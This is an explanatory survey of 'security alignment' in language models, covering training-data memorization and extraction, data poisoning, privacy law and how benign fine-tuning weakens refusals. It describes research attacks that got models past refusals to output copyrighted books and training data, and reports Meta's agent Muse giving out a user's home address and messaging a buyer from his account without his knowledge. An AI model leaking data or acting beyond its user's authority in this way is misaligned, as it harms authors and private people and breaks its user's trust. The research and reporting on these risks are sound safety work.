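# Security Alignment of Language Models: Keeping Data Intact, Private and Free of Harmful Content Through Updates

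## What does security alignment cover that value alignment does not?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train these models on very large collections of text, then train them further to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. Researchers call this further training alignment. Most writing on the subject is about value alignment, which concerns whether a model's answers follow ethical guidelines and suit its users. Security alignment concerns information, and means training and maintaining a model so that it does not reproduce harmful content, leak data or learn from corrupted data, even after someone changes the model.

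Most of the difficulty comes from the last condition, that protections survive updates, because developers and their customers keep changing models after release. They add recent facts, adapt a general model to a bank or a clinic, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or try to remove data they had no right to use. Any of these updates may remove a protection that had passed every test.

### Where the term comes from

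In *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) surveyed how a model can keep learning after its first training. They argue that alignment, traditionally done once before release, has to be repeated because standards and expectations change. They call this continual alignment and divide it into value alignment and security alignment. They describe security alignment as "safeguarding the integrity and security of the data processed by LLMs" (large language models), which includes keeping harmful information from spreading further and guarding against data leaks.

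They give the idea only part of one paragraph and cite four works in support, all on harmful output after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained aligned models on a mix of useful examples and biased, toxic or harmful ones, and proposed a filter for the unsafe examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models and tested them on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The other two works, by Zhan and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues, also examine how fine-tuning removes a model's safety training.

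None of the four measures whether a model leaks its training data. Zhao and colleagues come close to covering the integrity half of the definition, since a company's old chat logs containing abuse are a kind of bad data, but they assert the half about leaks without testing it. The definition is still usable, but the evidence on leaks has to come from elsewhere, mostly from privacy researchers who never use the term "security alignment".

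### Three goals, and how a well-mannered model can miss them

The definition becomes easier to test once it is split into goals:

- **No harmful content reproduced.** The model does not pass on dangerous or abusive material that it has absorbed, such as working instructions for a weapon.
- **No data leaked.** The model does not disclose personal or confidential information, whether it picked that up in training or received it from a user.
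- **No corrupted data learned.** False or manipulated material that someone has placed in the training data does not change what the model does.

These goals match fairly well with the four categories of attack on generative AI listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Poisoning corresponds to corrupted data, privacy to leaks and misuse to harmful content. Evasion, where an attacker alters an input to get a wrong output, matches none of the three goals. The larger difference is that the NIST list covers only attacks, while a model can fail to meet any of these goals without an attacker.

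A polite, well-meaning assistant can still leak private data. For example, a user might want to send a get-well card to someone they have only read about, and the assistant might recite that stranger's street address from its training data. A person comparing this answer with a vaguer one might well prefer it, so a developer who trains on people's preferences could end up rewarding the leak. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the chatbot gave the writer their own address and phone number, though both were out of date.

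The information need not come from training data. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. Sharing an address is a normal part of a sale once a pickup is agreed, but Muse lacked contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether, in a particular situation, it may pass on information it has received.

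Corrupted data can harm a system even when its task has little to do with values. NIST (2025) describes a case at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. After the system's release, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, counting on the system's continuous updates to incorporate them. The service then began to misclassify that family.

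Value alignment and security alignment both involve training a model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon is following its developer's ethical guidelines and also keeping harmful content from users. That refusal is enough for value alignment but not quite enough for security alignment, because the model may still contain the instructions, and a later update can weaken the refusal without removing them.

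### Other names for the same ground

The literature covers these problems under several names. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) deals with harmful content after updates and calls the subject safety. Work on leaks usually appears under privacy. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) uses "security alignment" in a different sense, to mean hardening a model by attacking it on purpose and training it on the results.

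Authors also disagree about where safety ends and security begins. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. On that view, a clinic has a safety problem if it fine-tunes a model on harmless records and the model loses its refusals as a side effect. If an attacker removes the same refusals on purpose, that is a security problem, even if the two resulting models answer identically. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) instead measures safety against the risk a society will tolerate and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. By that standard, a refusal trained to follow a developer's policy counts as security, whoever makes the request.

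Security alignment, as Zheng and colleagues define it, concerns what happens to the information, so an accident can violate it as badly as an attack. It therefore doesn't follow the divisions in either scheme.

### Where a model keeps what it has learned

To see why updates are so troublesome one has to know roughly how training works. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads a text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or part of one). Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the average error over a text of $T$ tokens as

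$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, it adds about 1.39 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at full certainty nothing.

The probabilities come out of a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest. The training program computes it for a small batch of text and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

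$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Pretraining consists of a vast number of such steps.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a pretrained model can continue a text but may not follow an instruction, because it hasn't been trained to. Developers therefore fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, then use preference training, in which the model learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes refusals to these later stages. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the grammar, facts and any private details the model absorbed earlier.

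Those weights do not store each fact in a separate place. Suppose a web page in the training data contains someone's phone number. The training step on that page shifts many weights slightly, and the next step, on an unrelated page, shifts many of the same weights again. An administrator could look up the number in a database and delete it, but in the model it exists only as a tendency of the whole calculation to produce those digits after certain words. Chen and colleagues make the general point that new updates disturb patterns that already encode older behaviour, rather than appending isolated facts.

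Some weights do matter more than others for a given fact, and Zheng and colleagues describe editing methods for finding the neurons or layers most relevant to it. But those weights also affect other things the model does, so removing information from them requires another update, which has side effects of its own.

### The kinds of update

"Update" here covers any later change to a released model, including changes that involve no training.

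| Update | What changes | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | The weights, through more next-token training on new text | Adding financial or medical knowledge |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, through training on a smaller set of examples | Building a customer-service assistant |
| Fine-tuning of an add-on (LoRA, adapters) | A small set of new weights; the original ones stay fixed | The same, at lower cost |
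| Preference training | The weights, towards answers that people prefer | Applying a revised policy |
| Editing | Selected weights, or a small attached store of corrections | Correcting one fact, such as Pluto's status as a planet |
| Unlearning | Usually the weights, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data | Meeting a deletion request |
| Compression to fewer bits | The precision of the weights | Running on cheaper hardware |
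| Change to an external memory | Text stored outside the weights | Remembering a user's habits |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a model. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ and $A$ are eight entries wide on their short side, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A developer can later detach $B$ and $A$. While they are attached, the model's answers come from the sum, so a refusal can disappear even though no original weight has changed.

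Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning in a form that covers both cases, as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the starting weights:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i,u_i];\, \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Each of the $m$ examples has a standing instruction $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$, and the search is for the change that makes the desired answers most probable. The sum has no term for earlier refusals or private data, which may help explain why fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless.

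Compression changes a model's weights without using any examples. A weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16 can take only 16 possible values, so the program rounds each weight to one of them, and nobody chooses how the rounding errors affect the model's behaviour.

External memory is the exception because its contents are stored in a known place, so a developer can delete a stored note. Deletion may not happen by default, though. Sataua reports that users of OpenAI's agents, called dots, can switch off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but that this does not automatically erase what the agent has already received. Memory also lets an agent's behaviour drift while its weights stay the same. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes agents that write knowledge and skills to such a memory and use them later, and it lists as an open question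 how to assure that an agent stays aligned as it keeps learning.

### Continual alignment as a single objective

An obvious remedy is to put the missing concern into the formula. Chen and colleagues write continual alignment as one quantity for training to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t}) - \gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

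The first term is the error on current preferences. The retention term $\mathcal{R}$ grows as the model's behaviour $\pi_\theta$ departs from that of its earlier aligned versions $\pi_{<t}$, and $\lambda$ is its weight. $\mathcal{M}_{<t}$ is an optional credit, weighted by $\gamma$, for drawing on records of past preferences.

$\mathcal{R}$ works well for refusals, because the new model should decline the requests the old one declined, and $\mathcal{R}$ penalizes differences. It fits the other goals less well. If an earlier version had memorized an address but rarely produced it, its behaviour may still count as worth retaining, because $\mathcal{R}$ compares answers, not what the weights could yield under other questions. If the earlier version had learned from corrupted data, $\mathcal{R}$ helps to preserve the fault. Retention also works against unlearning unless the developer exempts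 the material to be unlearned.

Chen and colleagues see a related gap in value alignment. They distinguish alignment forgetting, where good behaviour decays, from alignment conflict, where two active norms are incompatible, and they find that most current methods address only forgetting. The memory term also raises a privacy question, because past preferences come from people. Elsewhere in the survey, they note that methods that replay old data leave privacy concerns unresolved when the developer has to keep the raw samples.

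## What can a model reveal of the data it was trained on?

A language model can reproduce part of its training text word for word. The part is usually tiny, but researchers have extracted nearly complete novels from a few models. Models can also reproduce personal details, such as phone numbers, because training processes them as tokens like any other text.

### Memorization, extraction and guessing

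*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training data as memorized when someone could rebuild a large part of it, nearly exactly, from the model by any means. Extraction is narrower and requires a user to deliberately get the model to output the copy. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs the copy, whatever the user intended. A successful extraction therefore proves memorization, but a failed one proves little, because the text may still be in the weights and a different prompt might have produced it.

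Membership inference reveals only whether the developer trained on a record the tester already has. The tester typically checks whether the model's error on that record is suspiciously low. A positive result can still do harm. For instance, if everyone in the training data was a patient at the same clinic, it reveals that the person in the record was a patient there. In an October 2026 lecture summarized in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said that such tests provide evidence but no definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about the original training data.

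A model may also give a correct answer by guessing. If every email address at a firm consists of the employee's first name, a dot and their last name, a model can give Maria Keller's address even if it never appeared in the training data. It is very unlikely to guess her phone number, since even with a known area code, the remaining seven digits allow ten million possibilities.

### What makes a passage stick

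Memorization is a by-product of reducing the training error described earlier, which is lowest on a passage that the model can reproduce with certainty. A single training step on a passage contributes little to memorizing it, and steps on other texts partly undo that effect, but the small effects add up when the passage appears hundreds of times.

*Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) names repetition as the strongest influence on memorization, ahead of model size. Distinctive wording also makes memorization more likely. The training text contains thousands of different continuations of "I look forward to", and the model spreads its probability over them, but there may be only one continuation of a rare surname followed by "can be reached at". Larger models generally memorize more because they have more weights in which to store such detail.

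Most of what a model can reveal of its training data was known by 2023. As Rijo recounts, in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text, including some personal contact details. A year later, Carlini and others showed that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an instruction that made ChatGPT drop its conversational behaviour and emit training data at 150 times the normal rate. Those models are long out of date, but the ChatGPT result still matters for security alignment because it suggests that training the model to be a polite assistant hid the memorized text without removing it.

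### From one attempt to many

Older studies usually put a question to the model once and recorded whether the passage came out. But a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can yield a passage on one attempt and fail on the next. It makes more sense to speak of a probability $p$ that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability $1-p$, all of $n$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of getting the passage at least once is

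$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.01$ chance of extracting the passage, the chance that at least one of $n = 500$ attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. A single request will probably fail, but someone who runs a script for an afternoon is almost certain to get the passage. At $p = 0.001$, the chance over 500 attempts is about 39%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ is constant. A provider that blocks an account after ten suspicious requests lowers $n$ without changing $p$.

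With access to the model's token probabilities, a researcher who already has the text can compute $p$ without making any attempts. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the passage in turn:

$$p = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Small differences in the probability of each token become large over a whole passage. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%.

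### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have trained on. They chose half of the books at random, and for the other half they mixed popular and obscure titles with works by authors who were suing Meta.

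They took a stretch of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a stretch as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable continuation.

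The researchers ran two checks to see whether a threshold of one in a thousand was low enough to count lucky guesses as memorization. The first used Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. Tested on one such book, the model produced only famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which it had very likely learned from other sources. The second check used books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models under test. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, the probability of even the most likely continuation was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Luck can't explain the passages the researchers counted, and the true amount of memorization is probably higher than their figures.

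Most of the models memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions are extreme. The following figures show how much of two novels can be extracted at three levels of probability. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
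| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The number in a model's name is its count of weights in billions. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, yet the later one memorized far more of *Harry Potter*, so size cannot be the main reason. The difference presumably comes from what Meta trained them on and how often. This fits Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that how much a model memorizes results from the developer's training choices.

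Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. With random sampling turned off, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

Counting only exact matches can make extraction look harder than it is. A continuation with $p$ near 0.1% would take about a thousand attempts to reproduce exactly. But according to a note in the same study, the group's later work found that such passages often come out on the first try with only a comma or a word changed here and there.

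### Models behind a chat service

Companies that sell access to a model can add refusals and filters, and they seldom let outsiders see token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The team asked each model to continue a book from a short opening and, if it did, kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied straight away. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused until the team used a known automated attack.

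They scored each run by how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, but most experiments recovered 10% or less. They also warn against using the figures to rank the models, because the settings differed between models.

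The 4% figure for GPT-4.1 is the hardest to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The figure may reflect how little the model had memorized or how well the refusal worked. An outside observer can't tell which, but the difference matters after an update, because fine-tuning can weaken a refusal and so expose memorized text. Rijo puts the cost of the *Harry Potter* run at $2.44 for Gemini and between $55 and $135 per book for Claude, too little to deter anyone who wanted the text.

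Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. All four models have since been superseded. A company may have fixed the problem in a later model, but a newer release alone is not evidence that it did.

### Personal data

There is less evidence on personal data. Anyone can compare an output with a published novel, but a tester needs a private record to confirm that it leaked. Habernal described the same obstacle in his lecture, noting that public data may already be in the training set, synthetic data has its limits, and truly private data is difficult to share. Memorization also makes anonymization hard to test. If a model identifies the person behind an anonymized text, the anonymization may have failed, or the model may have memorized the original.

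The available evidence points to a real but uneven risk. Rijo mentions a study, cited in a draft expert report for the Council of Europe, in which certain trigger words raised the output of memorized data up to 164 times above a neutral control. Extracting email signatures in that study cost around $200. Signatures are a likely target because people attach the same few lines to every message. The Gizmodo writer whose address and phone number came out of ChatGPT could check them, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

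Results for books apply only partly to personal details. A phone number that appears on one obscure page is more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. But personal details are short, and $p$ is generally higher for short strings. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, it produces a 50-token paragraph about once in 70,000 attempts and a five-token phone number about once in three. A model that looks safe when tested on long passages could therefore still reveal numbers and addresses.

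### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

AI companies and their investors have long said that models rarely reproduce their training data. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office that research had shown extremely low rates of memorization. The best figures now come from the lawsuit that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Rijo, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found rates no higher than that, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

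Both sides also tried harder methods. More than 68,000 outputs, from prompts covering 710 of the disputed works, contained no regurgitation. The publishers' experts ran over 250 million prompts on non-public models and settings available only to programmers, and got the models to partially regurgitate fewer than 2.6% of the works. On average, they recovered less than 4.4% of each.

The two sides roughly agree on the count but disagree about what it can be used for. A rate per conversation is the right figure for estimating how many users come across copied text by accident, though the total depends on traffic. At this rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. An author can't use the rate to judge whether someone who wants a particular book could get it, because almost nobody in those 20 million conversations was trying to. The rate was also measured on a service with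 its refusals and filters in place, so it is weak evidence of what the weights contain.

Averages over works can mislead in a similar way. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. A collection of 1,000 equally long books would show the same average if the model had memorized six of them completely and nothing from the rest. The six authors couldn't learn from that average that their books were memorized, and it could falsely reassure a person worried about their home address. A developer that wants to know whether a particular record can leak has to test that record.

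### Data from the conversation

A model can also leak information that was never in its training data. Before the model answers, the provider's software gives it a single sequence of text containing the developer's instructions, any documents the user has uploaded, notes from an external memory, fetched web pages, and the conversation so far. The model computes its next token from all of this text. It can copy a line from the sequence far more easily than it can reproduce one from its weights, and nothing in the calculation marks which lines the recipient of the answer is allowed to see.

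Protection then depends on contextual privacy and on the provider's checks around the model. These protections failed when Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address. Reasoning traces, the working notes that many current models write before answering, increase the risk. A model may leave a medical detail out of its reply but include it in the trace. The detail then leaks if the application stores the trace, displays it or passes it to another program.

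From outside, it is easy to confuse text a model has memorized with text its software has retrieved. In May 2026 the broadcaster CNN sued the search company Perplexity over more than 17,000 works. According to Rijo's description of the complaint, Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was on the same screen. An assistant can do this without having memorized the article, so removing the article from the model's weights would not prevent it. Preventing it requires controlling what the software fetches and passes on. Courts have begun to consider retrieval separately. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that copies made while a chatbot retrieves news articles can be legally relevant, depending on the circumstances.

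The context normally disappears from the model when the conversation ends, although the provider may keep a log. Logs can end up with a court's experts, as with the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case. Some providers also train on customers' chats unless the customer switches this off. They select and filter the chats, then train on them as they would on web pages. A remark made once will probably leave little trace, but an employee who pastes the same client list into fifty chats supplies the repetition that favours memorization. Deleting the chats from the account after training does not change the weights. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training, has to be in place before training starts.

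### What the law makes of memorized data

In November 2025, two European courts ruling within a week of each other disagreed on whether a model that can produce a text contains a copy of it.

The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to very simple questions. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to point to specific, definable data inside the model. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes their conclusion that both the memorization and the output infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists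 the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The picture agency Getty Images had withdrawn its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy, as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. She gave permission to appeal on a point where "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* dates the Court of Appeal hearing to 2026.

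The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because they rest on different facts. The English judge started from the finding that Stable Diffusion stores no works, while the Munich judges started from nine songs that a model reproduced on request. A British court considering Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* would have different facts from those in the Stable Diffusion case.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. The Munich judges saw no need to refer their case to it, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, and pointed to a pending Hungarian case, Like Company v Google, that was expected to clarify the issues. In his opinion in that case, Maciej Szpunar advised the EU court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The opinion still discusses training,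 though in places only provisionally.

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Cooper and Grimmelmann had previously argued that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, however hard the work is to extract. Under the functional test, an update could turn a model into a copy. If a customer's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, a book that was hard to extract may become easy to extract, even though nobody has added any of the book's text to the model.

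European data protection law already has a test based on likelihood. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national privacy regulators, set it out in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the law, only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone extracts the data of people in the training set, and that such data appear in replies to queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must judge case by case, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A low rate of such replies in ordinary conversations is evidence about the second likelihood but hardly any about the first, because a determined person may make 500 attempts.

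If a model fails that test, people can invoke their data protection rights against it, including the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. A person can demand deletion if, for example, a company processed their data unlawfully, or if they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground. There are exceptions, such as for freedom of expression. Meeting such a demand is hard once a model has memorized the data. Deleting the record from the training set leaves the weights unchanged, and filtering the model's answers doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Retraining from scratch without the record would work, but few developers would pay for that to satisfy one request. Unlearning has therefore attracted interest, although researchers disagree about whether it removes information or hides it. Under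 the Board's opinion, regulators may also order a company that developed a model unlawfully to delete the dataset or the model itself.

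## Why does new training bring harmful answers back?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They tested each model on their own set of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

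| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones behave similarly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions weakened refusals most, while training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect on them. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points.

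Other researchers, including Zhan et al. and Lermen et al., have shown that people can also use fine-tuning to remove refusals deliberately. The accidental loss of refusals is harder to explain, because nothing in Alpaca indicates that harmful requests are acceptable.

### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused a test request for help with a bank robbery. It began to lay out a plan after training on Alpaca, a dataset that contains no instructions for robbing banks. The model must have already had the knowledge from pretraining, and refusal training had only taught it to decline.

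After fine-tuning, a model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Both changes would lower the refusal rate, so to tell them apart, Cao and colleagues examined the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

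At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The probe's separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank a few tokens later, at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first word of its answer. The median separation there was 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The more a version's compliance had risen, the smaller the separation was.

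A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information, but not that the model uses it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to establish cause by copying internal states from an aligned model into its fine-tuned version where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that state nearly determines the next word, so copying it is close to copying the refusal itself.

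Their recovery experiment is more convincing. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had caused widespread harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to zero. Ten examples could plausibly get a model to refuse again if it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but they could hardly teach it that distinction from scratch.

### The first few words

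The probe results point to the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that refusal training mainly changes how answers begin. In its tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Their argument rests on the fact that the probability of a harmful answer, like that of a memorized passage, is a product:

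$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose the two factors are 0.8 and 0.9 before refusal training, so the model answers harmfully 72% of the time. Training could cut the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second at 0.9. The model would then look safe, giving a harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts. If a later update raised the first factor to 0.5, the rate would rise to 45%, even though the update had taught the model nothing harmful.

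Several experiments suggest that real models are like this. Without any refusal training, Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of harmful instructions harmfully. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the same model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. They also compared the probabilities that models with and without refusal training assigned to each token of harmful answers, and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. When they gave the refusal-trained model the opening of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases.

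Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In preference training, the model learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it never learns to recover from one.

One experiment tested whether changes to the first words of a model's answers cause the loss of refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. A Gemma model from Google barely lost its refusals on the same data even without the penalty, so its results provide little evidence either way.

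Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different order of training that made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and the 100th token. Models also seem to hold information that could support refusals at that depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harmfulness remains readable in a model's internal states deep into a harmful answer and becomes clearer as the answer goes on.

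### Forgetting

Qi and colleagues (2023) suggested catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it. Refusing is a learned skill, and fine-tuning on data with no refusals may weaken it, just as training on French might weaken a model's German. The probe results are evidence against the strongest version of this idea, in which the model loses the ability to recognize harmful requests, but it could still lose the ability to refuse them.

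*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* draws on a 2024 theory of "elasticity" by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. In their account, each dataset a model has learned from pulls its behaviour towards that data, and larger datasets pull harder. Models see far more pretraining data than refusal examples, so a disturbance such as new training tends to move them back towards their behaviour before alignment. The theory also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster.

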